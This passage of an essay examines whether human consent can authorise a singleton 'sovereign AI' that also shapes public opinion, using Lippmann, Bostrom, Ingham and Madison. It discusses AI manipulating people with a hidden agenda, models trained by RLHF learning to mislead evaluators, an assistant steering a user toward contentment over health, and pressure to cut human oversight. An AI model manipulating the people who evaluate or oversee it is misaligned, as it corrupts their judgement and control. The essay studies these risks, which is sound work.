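# Rival Powers as a Limit on Manufactured Consent, and What Happens to That Limit under a Sovereign AI

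## A sovereign AI that defers to opinions it can shape

Most modern governments claim to rule with the consent of the people they govern, and all of them help form those people's opinions. They run schools, publish statistics, brief journalists and campaign for their own policies. Consent is manufactured when an authority has itself produced most of the approval it cites to justify its power. Democratic theory has long relied on rivals to limit this. Opposition leaders, an independent press, separate branches of government and other countries people can move to all make it harder for a single authority to teach the public what to want.

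Some writers on artificial intelligence think that a single superintelligent system, one that far exceeds people in virtually every kind of thinking, might one day run much of the world's affairs without rivals. Several proposals would have such a system take its direction from human judgment. But the system would also be the strongest influence on that judgment, so it is unclear whether it could still learn anything from human approval, or whether that approval could give it any right to act.

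### Manufactured consent

The phrase "manufactured consent" goes back to the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote of "the manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He regarded creating consent as a very old art that psychological research and modern communications had greatly improved. A leader can do it without lying. Many people may share a feeling, such as that prices are too high or that some foreign country is hostile, but the feeling doesn't determine a particular policy. The leader voices it, wins trust by doing so, and then proposes a programme that may be connected to the feeling only in words. Leaders often say they found the programme already in the public mind. Lippmann thought that those who believe this are usually deceiving themselves.

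People in office have a further advantage. They hold the papers, they sat in the meetings, and they decide which facts come out and in what setting, so that "every official is in some degree a censor". Lippmann argued that even when a leader consults widely and in good faith, many of those who agree will lack the time or background to understand the choice. Joseph Schumpeter, an economist writing twenty years later, called the result a "manufactured will".

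Economists use the term endogenous preferences for wants and opinions that come partly from the institutions meant to serve them. Someone who grew up with a national health service and cannot imagine living without one has an endogenous preference for it. This origin alone does not discredit a preference, because no preference forms free of all institutions. Manufactured consent is a narrower and more troubling case, because the party asking for permission did most of the shaping.

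Suppose an authority proposes to abolish a local court in which residents settle one another's small disputes. At first, most residents don't want to lose it. For a year the authority acts as everyone's main adviser. It answers questions about the court, explains the alternatives and talks people through their doubts, without lying to or threatening anyone. Then it holds a vote, counts the ballots honestly, and wins by 92 to 8.

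The residents may have learned that the court was slow and unfair to newcomers, and changed their minds for good reasons. Or they may have spent a year hearing accurate facts from an adviser that could predict which ones would sway them and chose those. The count is the same either way, so the ballots alone do not show how much evidence the vote gives that abolition is a good idea. That depends on the probability of such a majority if abolition is a good idea, divided by its probability if abolition is a bad one. If the adviser could have won 92 per cent nine times out of ten in either case, the ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the vote gives no information about the court. If it could have done so nine times out of ten for a good proposal but only one time in ten for a bad one, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the same 92 votes are strong evidence for abolition.

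Votes give permission as well as evidence. An opinion poll can inform a government without authorising it to do anything. A vote that is poor evidence might still authorise a decision, because people may be entitled to keep or close their own court even when they are wrong about its merits.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts possible superintelligent systems by how they would act. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and may have broad, long-term goals. (Policy writers now commonly use "sovereign AI" in an unrelated sense, to mean a country's capacity to build AI at home from its own data; the Atlantic Council has collected several such definitions.) An oracle would answer residents' questions about the local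 court, and a genie would close the court when told to. A sovereign pursuing a wider aim, such as fairer justice, might decide on its own that the court should be closed.

These types differ by degree. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, places them on two scales, how far a system pursues goals and how much continuing say people have in what it does. Sovereigns pursue goals with little continuing oversight. An AI that only did an office job would also be a sovereign by that test, so calling an AI a sovereign does not in itself imply that it is powerful.

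Keeping to oracles would not avoid the whole difficulty, because an oracle's answers can also shape opinion. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that an oracle could choose its answers to "subtly manipulate us" into serving a hidden agenda. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues for building AI without goals of its own, concedes that even an oracle with no agenda affects the world through the people who act on its answers, and that a prediction can change the probability of the thing predicted. For example, an honest forecast that the court will lose the vote may keep its defenders at home. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and classes a question-answering system that interacts with a lasting world as already an agent, one whose actions consist of text. Unlike an oracle, a sovereign is both the adviser and the authority seeking approval.

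There are also practical reasons to expect something more autonomous than an oracle. *From AGI to ASI* describes economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight, and *Superintelligence 15* explains part of this pressure: someone has to be there to give instructions and consent, which takes labour and can be very slow. Well-supervised systems may therefore lose out to less supervised ones.

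*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Many sovereign AIs might compete with one another, in which case none would be a singleton, and a human world government might be a singleton with no AI in it. The worrying case for consent is a sovereign AI that is also a singleton, and "sovereign AI" has that meaning from here on.

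A singleton could stop arms races and other contests that independent powers cannot easily end, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. He also warned that a bad singleton would lack the correctives available in a world of many states. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, other states can overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, and better-off societies nearby can serve as a model for reform.

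### Why such an AI would ask, and what it would hear

One reason to have a superintelligent system defer to people, even if it knows better, is that its builders may not trust themselves to write down the right goals. They could instead specify a method for finding out what people value, an approach that AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* calls indirect normativity. Another reason is political. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund's point that superior knowledge does not by itself confer a right to rule. Even a system that was right about the court would need something more to have the right to close it, and the residents' consent is an obvious candidate.

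The simplest design defers to people's present judgment. The system proposes, people vote, and the system abides by the result. A more ambitious design defers to an idealised version of that judgment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. A later restatement on Arbital reserves the idea for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target.

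The system can influence people's present judgment, and the better it is as an adviser, the stronger that influence. Under Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, as AI Impacts records it, we should defer to a superintelligence's position whenever feasible, because its beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true on most topics. This is sensible advice on its own, but it creates a loop when the system also defers to us. The residents rely on the adviser to tell them what the court does and what would replace it, while the adviser relies on the residents to say whether the court should stay, so much of what it hears from them is its own opinion.

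*Superintelligence 15* finds limits to having the system preview everything it plans so that people can judge it. The future is too large to fit into a conversation, so the system has to summarise, and people will notice a subtle flaw only if the system draws their attention to it. Even a scrupulous summary involves selection, and the residents could not easily check that selection for bias. Rost notes that ordinary delegation works because those who delegate can monitor their agent and take the power back, whereas a superintelligent agent would understand them far better than they understood it.

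Idealised judgment looks safer, but it offers only partial protection. If the extrapolated residents know everything relevant about the court, a year of slanted facts should not affect their conclusions. However, the extrapolation has to start from people as they are, which Yudkowsky compares to climbing a mountain from the foothills of the current self. Advice that changed what the residents believe might make no difference to the result, but advice that changed what they care about, or what sort of people they hope to become, could lead the extrapolation to a different result.

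Yudkowsky himself raised a further complication. The process looks ahead to what people will value, but its own output would be "one of the major forces shaping the future", and he was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion. He guessed that it would hurt people if the system argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, and he wanted humanity to invent its own philosophies. But he also expected the arrangement to turn into direct voting once people had grown wise enough, and by then the voters might have spent their whole lives under rules the system had put in place, which would affect them even if it never argued with them.

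### The argument

These worries combine into an argument with five premises.

1. Authorities can shape the opinion they answer to.
2. In human polities, rivals limit this.
3. Nothing else would limit it enough.
4. A sovereign AI would face no such rivals.
5. It could not supply them by design.

So human approval would neither guide a sovereign AI nor authorise it. In the example, the authority would have won 92 to 8 whatever the court was like, and winning would not give it the right to close the court.

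Premise 2 is needed because every elected government shapes opinion. Without some account of what keeps that shaping in check, the same reasoning would strip all of them of their authority. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that approval stops counting once nothing limits the party that shapes it. Philosophers disagree about this, and much depends on whether the authority merely influences opinion or has dominating control over it, meaning that it can make the public want whatever it chooses.

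Hardly anyone denies the weak form of premise 1, but people dispute how far the shaping can go. Premise 2 has a long tradition behind it, including James Madison, Schumpeter and the political scientist Robert Dahl, but critics question whether competing persuaders correct one another or just add to the manipulation. Premise 3 is probably the most vulnerable, since it has to rule out that people can leave, remember how the court treated them or keep doubts to themselves, and that an authority with good motives might not want to manipulate anyone.

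Premise 4 is not true by definition. No one can overthrow a singleton, but others might still compete with it to shape opinion. Bostrom allowed that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals. He also supposed that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a range of different societies within itself, in case it went wrong. *Superintelligence* suggests a similar precaution for oracles, which is to build several with different code so that people could compare their answers. Both ideas count against premise 5, unless a voice that an authority created and could switch off does not count as a rival.

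## When shaped opinion still counts as consent

All opinions form under outside influence, so shaping deprives approval of its value only beyond some limit. The political theorist Sean Ingham (2016) proposes such a limit in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*.

Ingham is answering Schumpeter, who held that the citizens of a democracy choose their rulers but do not rule. Schumpeter thought that most citizens have no definite view on most policies, and that politicians and interest groups can manufacture the views citizens do have. Ingham grants both claims for the sake of argument but denies that it follows that citizens do not rule.

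### Controlling policy and controlling the public

To explain what control means, Ingham imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank. The banker fears for his job, so he sets whatever monetary policy he thinks the autocrat wants. The autocrat controls monetary policy even if he has no preference about it, because the banker would follow any preference he had.

Control in this sense is counterfactual dependence, meaning that the outcome would follow the controller's will, whatever it was. The controller must be capable of having a will, so an autocrat in a coma controls nothing. The people control policy if officials would enact any policy the people collectively wanted, as officials who fear losing the next election might. Citizens can therefore control matters on which they have no opinion.

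Majority preferences can form a cycle, which complicates the simplest reading of "collectively" as "by a majority". One majority may prefer x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x, so that every option loses to some other. Ingham sets this problem aside in the Schumpeter article, but his separate article *Social Choice and Popular Control* defines a formal sense in which majorities can have control even when their preferences are cyclic.

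Manipulation is the harder problem. Suppose the autocrat asks an adviser how a policy would affect unemployment, and the adviser can convince him of anything on that subject. The adviser can manipulate what the autocrat wants, but the policy still takes effect if and only if the autocrat wants it, which is why the adviser has a reason to manipulate him.

The autocrat loses control over unemployment, which he was trying to influence through the policy. Ingham compares him to a man who knows nothing about finance and whose self-interested adviser talks him into bad investments. The man controls his portfolio but not when he can retire. Similarly, the residents who vote on their local court control whether it closes, even if a persuasive authority has left them unable to control whether their disputes get a fair hearing.

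Ingham then makes the adviser stronger, so that the autocrat would want any policy the adviser wanted him to want. Policy depends on the autocrat's will, which depends on the adviser's, so the adviser controls policy through the autocrat. Aristotle, in *Politics*, described such a chain in democracies where popular decrees override the law. In the translation Ingham quotes, the people have power over all things, while the demagogues have "the supreme power over the opinion of the people". In Benjamin Jowett's translation, the demagogues hold the people's votes. Aristotle compared the demagogue to a tyrant's flatterer.

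This gives Schumpeter a better argument than his own, which Ingham sets out in three steps:

- C1. The people rule only if they control policy and no other agent, or group of agents, controls their will regarding policy.
- C2. Elites control the people's will regarding policy.
- C3. So the people do not rule.

Ingham disputes C2 but not C1. The chain also depends on officials carrying out the people's will, whatever produced it, and a constitution can weaken that link. In *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* (2017), the philosopher Philip Pettit agrees that people's preferences are too easy to manipulate to serve as a common will. He looks for popular control in constitutional limits and in people's power to contest what government does.

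### Influence and dominating control

Evidence for C2 has to show more than influence. The political scientist John Zaller found that citizens tend to take cues from party leaders, but Ingham's explanation of this implies that the leaders' power is limited. A voter with no time to read a bill can treat her party's support as a sign that the bill fits her values, so long as she thinks those values are why the party supports it. If a conservative party suddenly backed a massive expansion of welfare, many of its followers would conclude that its positions were no longer a reliable guide.

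Smaller departures can succeed. Ingham cites a survey experiment by John Bullock in which some Republicans read a made-up claim that their party supported expanding Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Their support for the expansion rose.

Dominating control is the ability to make the public want any policy the controller chooses, or at least any of a large range. An authority without this ability shapes opinion within bounds, because the public would keep rejecting many policies the authority might favour, however hard it tried to change people's minds. The bounds can differ by subject. A government that could win any vote about local courts, but not one on abolishing elections, would dominate opinion only about courts.

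Ingham conjectures that real electoral competition prevents dominating control. Two parties might each control their own supporters' opinions, but if they push in opposite directions, neither necessarily controls the majority's. They could still dominate opinion together if they agreed, but Ingham relies on their ambition to prevent this, since some party should be able to win votes by opposing a policy that has no independent popular support. Politicians as a class would then be unable to control public opinion, just as producers in a competitive market cannot control the price.

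He offers no direct evidence for this conjecture, and part of it is nearly true by definition, because he says that a system in which no party takes such an opportunity is not genuinely competitive. The conjecture also assumes that the opponent can find an effective way to make its case. A party eager to oppose the policy but far worse at persuasion than its rival might fail, and the rival would then control opinion despite the contest.

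### Approval as permission and as evidence

Ingham asks whether the people rule, which is a different question from whether their approval gives an authority the right to act. But his answer suggests a plausible condition for that right. Approval gives an authority permission only if the authority could not have got people to approve whatever it wanted, because otherwise it is in effect giving itself permission.

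Short of that point, manipulated people still have a power worth having. Ingham observes that advertisers influence what shoppers buy, but that nobody thinks it would make no difference if someone else spent the shoppers' income.

As evidence, approval can fail much sooner. Suppose that half of all proposals are good, and that people approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 200 proposals they approve 90 good ones and 30 bad ones, so 90 of the 120 approved proposals are good. Bayes's rule gives the same result:

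P(good | approved) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Without a persuader, approval raises the chance that a proposal is good from 50 to 75 per cent. Suppose a persuader secures approval for 99 of the 100 good proposals and 99 of the 100 bad ones. The chance that an approved proposal is good is then 99/198, the same 50 per cent as before anyone voted. Rejection becomes useless too, because one of the two rejected proposals is good, compared with only 10 of the 80 rejected without the persuader.

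Strong influence can also make approval better evidence that a proposal is good. A teacher who raised approval of good proposals to 99 per cent and cut approval of bad ones to 10 per cent would raise the chance that an approved proposal is good to 99/109, or about 91 per cent. As with the vote on the court, only the ratio of the two approval rates matters, and here it rises from 3 to 9.9.

Approval has already lost value as evidence in this way in AI training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. The training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points on question-answering and programming tasks, but the answers became barely more correct. People's error rate in evaluating programs rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent after the training. In one of the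 question-answering tests, it rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than random guessing.

### Hard cases

Ingham's definition does not mention lying, so a persuader who states only facts could still have dominating control. In *Power*, the sociologist Steven Lukes (2005) asked whether rational persuasion is a form of power. He was inclined to say both yes, because the persuader causes someone to think what she otherwise would not, and no, because she accepts the reasons for herself. He saw no way to reconcile the two descriptions.

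It helps to ask what else the persuader could have achieved. If the residents' adviser could have chosen other true facts and persuaded them to keep the court instead, then honesty does very little to limit what it can persuade them to do.

A persuader who could control opinion but leaves it alone still has dominating control. Ingham can hardly avoid this conclusion. The indifferent autocrat controls the bank because the banker would obey him, and a silent persuader likewise controls a public that would follow him. Ingham accepts a similar claim from theories of freedom such as Pettit's, that a slave is subject to his master's will even when the master lets him do as he pleases.

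He also objects to Zaller's definition of elite domination, which counts only cases where elites lead people to opinions they would not hold if they had the best available information and analysis. Under this definition, an elite with unlimited power over opinion would dominate no one as long as it always led people to the well-informed view.

The value of public approval as evidence, however, depends heavily on whether the persuader uses its power. If it stays silent, people judge for themselves and their approval is as informative as ever. But suppose it backs 80 out of 100 good proposals and 20 out of 100 bad ones, and the public approves exactly those. An approved proposal is then 80 per cent likely to be good, but anyone who knew the persuader had backed it, including the persuader itself, could have said so before the vote and learns nothing more about the proposal from the result.

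Parties that all agree do not necessarily control the public, since they may all favour clean drinking water for the same good reasons as everyone else. But if the public would also have followed them had they agreed on something different, over a large range of policies, Ingham accepts that the parties as a group control the people's will and that C3 follows. Whether opinion is bounded therefore depends not on the number of parties but on whether one of them would publicly disagree with the others, and whether voters would listen if it did.

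The hardest case is a person who later endorses the way she was persuaded. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns to soothe her worries about her health because that works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but content, and she endorses the influence, though it would have horrified her at the start. Carroll and colleagues conclude that judging a system by people's final views gives it "carte blanche" to influence them.

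Relying on her original views can also go wrong. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants to see more conspiracy theories. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, serving those preferences means keeping him one, and drawing him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues add that the same mathematics can describe a case in which the influence seems desirable, so we may not be able to tell from the formal model alone which version of Bob to trust.

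Asking what people would want if they knew more, as Yudkowsky proposes, is also not enough. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), when people's values themselves change, the new values may not be better informed in any sense. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats later endorsement as one of several constraints, along with keeping people's beliefs accurate and limiting manipulation.

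Endorsement is a kind of approval, so the same test applies to it. If the assistant could have led Alice to endorse anything it did to her, her endorsement adds neither evidence nor permission. Her endorsement counts for something if she might have looked back and objected.

### Real interests

Dominating control is close to what Lukes calls the third dimension of power. Dahl and his colleagues had studied power by looking at whose preferences won in open disputes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that the powerful can also keep grievances off the political agenda. In a book first published in 1974, Lukes argued that power is most effective when it stops grievances from forming, by shaping what people perceive and want so that they accept their place. An apparent consensus may then hide a conflict between the interests of the powerful and "the real interests of those they exclude".

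The political scientist Nelson Polsby had already objected to this way of talking, because an analyst who can assign interests to people whatever they do or say can attribute any disagreement to false consciousness, and no evidence about their behaviour could prove the analyst wrong. Lukes replied that people identify their own real interests when they choose with relative autonomy, independently of the power in question. But Ted Benton pointed out that an outside observer still has to decide when people are free enough of that power and whether someone else's has replaced it. He also doubted that a person with a radically different upbringing would still be the same person.

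Comparisons can sometimes show what people would have demanded. Lukes cites Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally polluted air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary, which US Steel dominated, waited until 1962. Lukes also cites Martha Nussbaum's account of women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose members soon stopped approving of traditions of deference. He grants that their change of mind is good evidence only if they were under no new pressure from elsewhere.

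The objection also has less force when people are mistaken only about means. Brian Leiter, in *How Are Ideologies False* (2025), distinguishes mistakes about what is intrinsically in a person's interest from mistakes about how to get it. Evidence might show residents that closing their court will not make justice quicker, but it could less easily show that they are wrong to care more about speed than about having neighbours as judges.

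Ingham's definition avoids much of this dispute because it depends only on whether the public's will follows the persuader's, not on what the public ought to want. One could also test for dominating control, at least in principle. An authority could choose half of a large number of towns at random, argue there for closing the local court, and argue in the other towns for keeping it. If it won nearly everywhere, it would have dominating control over opinion about courts, whatever the residents' real interests were. But Lukes wrote that, outside fictional dystopias, power over what people want is never more than partly effective.

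## Madison on factions, divided government and counterfeited opinion

Ingham relies on politicians' ambition to stop any one of them from controlling what the public wants. James Madison, who did much to design the United States constitution of 1787 and later became president, had already built a theory of government on the same kind of ambition. His best-known essays, which urged New Yorkers to ratify the constitution, are mainly about a different danger, a majority that uses its votes to oppress everyone else. He wrote about faked public opinion a few years later, after he had gone into opposition, and those writings are hard to reconcile with the earlier essays.

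### A majority too scattered to combine

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. Abolishing liberty would prevent factions, but he thought that worse than faction itself. He thought the alternative, "giving to every citizen the same opinions, the same passions, and the same interests", was impracticable. He argued that people reason fallibly, so they will disagree as long as they are free to reason, and that their unequal abilities bring them different amounts and kinds of property, which divide them further. Madison was therefore assuming that no one could persuade everybody of the same thing, and a persuader with dominating control over opinion would make that assumption false.

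Madison could not remove the causes of faction, so he tried to limit its effects. A minority faction loses the vote. His remedy for the more dangerous majority faction was a large country. If you "extend the sphere", he wrote, the country takes in more interests, and a majority is less likely to share an unjust motive. Even if it does, its members will find it harder to discover how many they are and to act together.

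A simple calculation shows why having more groups might help prevent an unjust majority. Suppose a country has three groups of equal size, and each has a 30 per cent chance of favouring some unjust law, whatever the other two think. The chance that at least two of them favour it is about 22 per cent. With 21 such groups, the chance that at least 11 favour it is less than 3 per cent. But this protection requires the groups to decide independently. If they all listen to one adviser, who has a 30 per cent chance of winning over every group and otherwise wins over none, the chance of an unjust majority is 30 per cent however many groups there are.

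Madison expected that factious leaders might "kindle a flame" in their own states but would be unable to spread it to the others. He also thought that people with a dishonest purpose trust one another less the more people whose agreement they need. Neither obstacle would do much to stop an AI adviser that talks to every citizen. It would need no fellow conspirators, and could offer creditors and debtors different reasons for supporting the same law.

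### A will independent of society

Madison probably wrote *The Federalist 51* (1788), although his co-author Alexander Hamilton also claimed it. The essay names two ways to protect a minority from an unjust majority. A society can contain so many separate interests that such a majority rarely forms, or it can have a will "independent of the majority", such as that of a hereditary or self-appointed ruler. Madison called the second protection precarious, because an independent power might side with the majority or turn against both majority and minority.

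Madison had set out the problem more fully in an October 1787 letter, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He wrote that a government should be neutral enough to stop one part of society from invading the rights of another, but controlled enough that it cannot pursue an interest opposed to everyone's. An absolute prince may be fairly neutral between his subjects and still sacrifice the happiness of them all.

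A sovereign AI would be an independent will of this kind. No faction could vote it out, so it could protect an unpopular minority, but no one could force it to. Madison argued that if Rhode Island left the union, its factions would oppress one another so persistently that they would soon call for a ruler independent of the people. People who argue for a singleton because it could end arms races appeal to a similar exhaustion with conflict.

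The comparison is imperfect, most obviously because an AI that abides by popular votes formally depends on society. But if it could win approval for anything it proposed, the votes would not constrain it in practice. Madison described a human version of this in his essay "Spirit of Governments", quoted in Colleen Sheehan's *Madison v. Hamilton* (2004). He wrote that a corrupt government enlists partisans whose tongues and pens support "a real domination of the few, under an apparent liberty of the many".

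Madison's prince might also be ambitious or greedy. A sovereign AI need not be either, so its motives could be safer than his. But its power could be more dangerous, because it might need no one's help, whereas a prince needed soldiers and tax collectors who could refuse to obey him.

In *Government*, a short essay of January 1792, Madison wrote that monarchy has two dangers, both of which grow with the size of the country. A good prince cannot see all that he ought to know, and a bad one has no reason to fear that people will combine against him. A sovereign AI could see far more than any prince, and could ask every resident about the local court each morning. But if it had also been advising them, their answers would partly reflect its advice. To learn what they would have thought without that advice, it would have to avoid advising some of them.

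### Opinion that a government can counterfeit

By 1791 Hamilton was running the treasury and Madison was attacking his policies. Between October 1791 and December 1792, Madison published 19 essays in a new newspaper, the *National Gazette*. Sheehan argues that the two men's basic disagreement was about public opinion. Hamilton thought of it as confidence in the government, which a good administration would earn by making people prosperous. He had learned from Jacques Necker, a French finance minister, that publicity about government finances could help produce that confidence. Madison wanted citizens to keep directing the government between elections, and opposed the idea that their political duty ended once they had chosen their representatives.

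Madison's *Public Opinion*, which shares its title with Lippmann's book, appeared in the newspaper in December 1791 and runs to five short paragraphs. It opens with the claim that public opinion limits every government and "is the real sovereign in every free one". Madison then distinguishes cases in which the government must obey public opinion from cases in which opinion is not yet fixed and the government may influence it. He thought this distinction would settle many disputes about how far a government should defer to the public.

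In the example of the local court, most residents at first wanted to keep the court. If that was their settled opinion, Madison's rule says the authority should have obeyed it instead of spending a year trying to change it. If they had never really considered the matter, the authority was free to argue with them. Madison gives no test for telling the two cases apart. An authority that could decide which opinions were settled could persuade people first, wait for the new opinion to settle, and then obey it.

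*Public Opinion* also contains an early version of Ingham's chain of control. Madison reasoned that, to the extent that opinion influences a government, whatever influences opinion influences the government too. He drew the hopeful conclusion that a declaration of rights can restrain a government by becoming part of what the public believes. But by the same reasoning, a demagogue or an adviser that everyone trusts would also have power over the government.

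Madison then argues that the larger a country is, the harder its real opinion is to find out and the "less difficult to be counterfeited." Counterfeiting opinion means misreporting what people think, but it can lead to manufacturing opinion, which means changing what they think. Madison observes that people respect what they presume to be the general opinion, and respect it more in a large country, where each of them also feels less significant. A resident who hears that nearly everyone wants the court closed may drop her objection, which brings real opinion slightly closer to the false report.

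His remedy was to help people communicate. He argued that good roads, domestic trade, a free press, newspapers that circulate everywhere and representatives who travel to and from every district have the same effect as making the country smaller. In *Consolidation*, another essay from the same month, he gave local institutions a similar role. Without them, millions of scattered people could not combine their voices and might eventually fall into "a universal silence and insensibility" that left the government to direct itself.

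Most of these remedies let citizens learn what other citizens think without relying on the central government's account. Better government polling would not be a substitute. A sovereign AI that questioned every resident daily might know exactly what they all thought, but unless residents could check with one another, they would have to trust its report of what the others had said.

This argument is in tension with the one in *The Federalist 10*. Distance makes it hard for a faction to organise, but it also makes it hard for citizens to organise against their rulers and easier for someone to misrepresent what they want. Newspapers reduce these problems for citizens, but they may also help factions organise, because factions can read them too. Madison had seen part of this before he wrote either essay. He told Jefferson that his argument about size held only for a country of "a mean extent",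 because people in too large a country could not easily combine to defend themselves against those in office.

Sheehan thinks the two arguments fit together. On her reading, Madison wanted a republic large enough to obstruct factions but well enough connected for a considered public opinion to form. She adds that size makes opinion harder for a faction to counterfeit, although Madison's own sentence suggests the opposite. His remark about distrust gives her broader reading some support. If dishonest plans spread poorly among large numbers of people and honest ones spread well, newspapers should help just majorities more than unjust ones. But members of an unjust majority often believe they are right, and then they have no reason to distrust one another or hide what they want.

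Madison had a chance to try his remedy in 1793, when Britain and France were at war. He believed that the commercial towns were giving a false impression that the American public favoured Britain. Sheehan recounts that Madison and James Monroe wrote a model resolution and planned to distribute it to meetings in the countryside, to bring out "the genuine sense" of the people. A meeting that adopted the resolution was weak evidence of what farmers would have said unprompted, because two politicians had written it, though farmers may well have agreed with every word. The meetings could still give the public a second account of its opinion to compare with the one from the towns.

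### Whether separated powers do the work

Madison's other famous mechanism sets the branches of government against one another. *The Federalist 51* argues that each branch should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing those of the others. Nor should the branches control one another's pay, or their independence would be "merely nominal". Officials also need a personal motive to resist encroachment, so Madison wanted ambition to counteract ambition, as when a legislator who enjoys power defends the powers of the legislature.

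This was a plan for protecting offices from one another, and it affects public opinion only indirectly. The officials Lippmann described could shape opinion because they decided which facts became public. A legislature defending its own powers has a reason to demand those facts from the executive and publish them.

Dahl doubted that constitutional checks deserved so much credit. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), he argued that a large country can still have a stable majority, and that separated powers cannot stop such a majority from acting. Hamilton had made a similar complaint at the constitutional convention, noting that even a large country's representatives meet in one room and can be swayed by one demagogue. Dahl thought the checks that groups in society place on one another mattered more than those in the constitution. He still wanted much of what Madison wanted. The handbook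 chapter *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory* traces the moral basis of Dahl's theory to the Madisonian system he rejected, because both men aimed to stop anyone from holding unchecked power.

The best reply is that Madison agreed with much of this. *The Federalist 51* calls dependence on the people the primary control on government and counts the separation of powers among the "auxiliary precautions". Sheehan also cites notes in which Madison looked for an equilibrium in "the interests & passions of the Society itself", and an essay in which he attributed the stability of British government more to public opinion than to the way it distributed power.

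Constitutional divisions can also protect the social rivals that Dahl valued. When Congress restricted criticism of the government in the Sedition Act of 1798, Madison turned to a state legislature. Sheehan reports his explanation that the Virginia Resolutions were meant to use the states to make the public reflect and to mobilise its opinion. Virginia's legislature could do this because the national government had not created it and could not dissolve it. An undivided government can more easily silence a varied society, though Dahl may be right that a varied society matters more than a divided government.

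The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes raised a different objection in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006). They argued that politicians' ambitions attach to their parties more than to their branches, so Congress has little reason to check the president when one party holds both Congress and the presidency. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves—Even Before Publication* presents the paper as a challenge to a piece of constitutional orthodoxy.

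New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* cites Congress's investigations of the Watergate scandal, domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra affair, all conducted while Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. These inquiries bear directly on consent because they exposed things that officials had hidden from the public. But the list is incomplete as evidence about parties, because it doesn't show how often Congress ignored comparable abuses when the president's own party controlled it.

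The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) treats such partisanship as a breakdown of Madison's system. On this view, members of Congress ought to protect its powers whoever is president. That preserves Madison's ideal but gives up his prediction, because he designed the system so that self-interest would lead members to protect those powers even when virtue failed.

A better reply is that parties are also internally divided. Gregory Elinson examined the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump, along with attempts to reform immigration, healthcare and social security law. He argues that disagreement within parties is central to how far a president can threaten Congress's authority, and that opposing-party majorities have not yet mounted a sustained defence of Congress's powers. *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* similarly argues that branches consist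 of many people and smaller bodies with different incentives. One-party government can therefore retain some checks, provided that people within it want different things and can risk saying so.

On either view, separate offices are not enough. If a sovereign AI divided itself into a legislature, an executive and a court that all shared its goals, the result would resemble a government in which one perfectly united party held every post.

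In his essay "Parties" (1792), Madison accepted that every political society has parties, and he thought that where a government could not prevent them, it should let them check one another. But he called it "absurd" to create new parties to add more checks, and, as Sheehan notes, compared this to promoting some vices to counteract others. He was writing about a country that already had many natural divisions, so his objection has less force where those have disappeared.

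Madison's remarks on judges are more encouraging. He expected permanent tenure to destroy "all sense of dependence" on the officials who appointed them. By that reasoning, an authority could create a real rival, as long as it could not later dismiss the rival or cut off its pay. But a president who tried to remove a judge would have to contend with Congress and the other courts, while only its own promise would stop a singleton from removing its rival.

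## Competing leaders and independent sources: Schumpeter, Galbraith and Dahl

Madison counted on ambitious officials to check one another. Twentieth-century writers looked instead to politicians competing for votes, large organisations bargaining with one another, and the variety of places where citizens can get information. Schumpeter is the usual starting point. He argued that competition determines which politicians get to manipulate the public, though readers often misread him as saying that it keeps manipulation within bounds.

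### The manufactured will

Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) attacks a doctrine he traces to the eighteenth century, that the people form a rational opinion on each question and elect representatives to carry it out. He argues that there is no common good that argument could bring everyone to accept. People differ over ultimate values, and even those who share a goal disagree about how to reach it, as when people who all want health disagree about vaccination.

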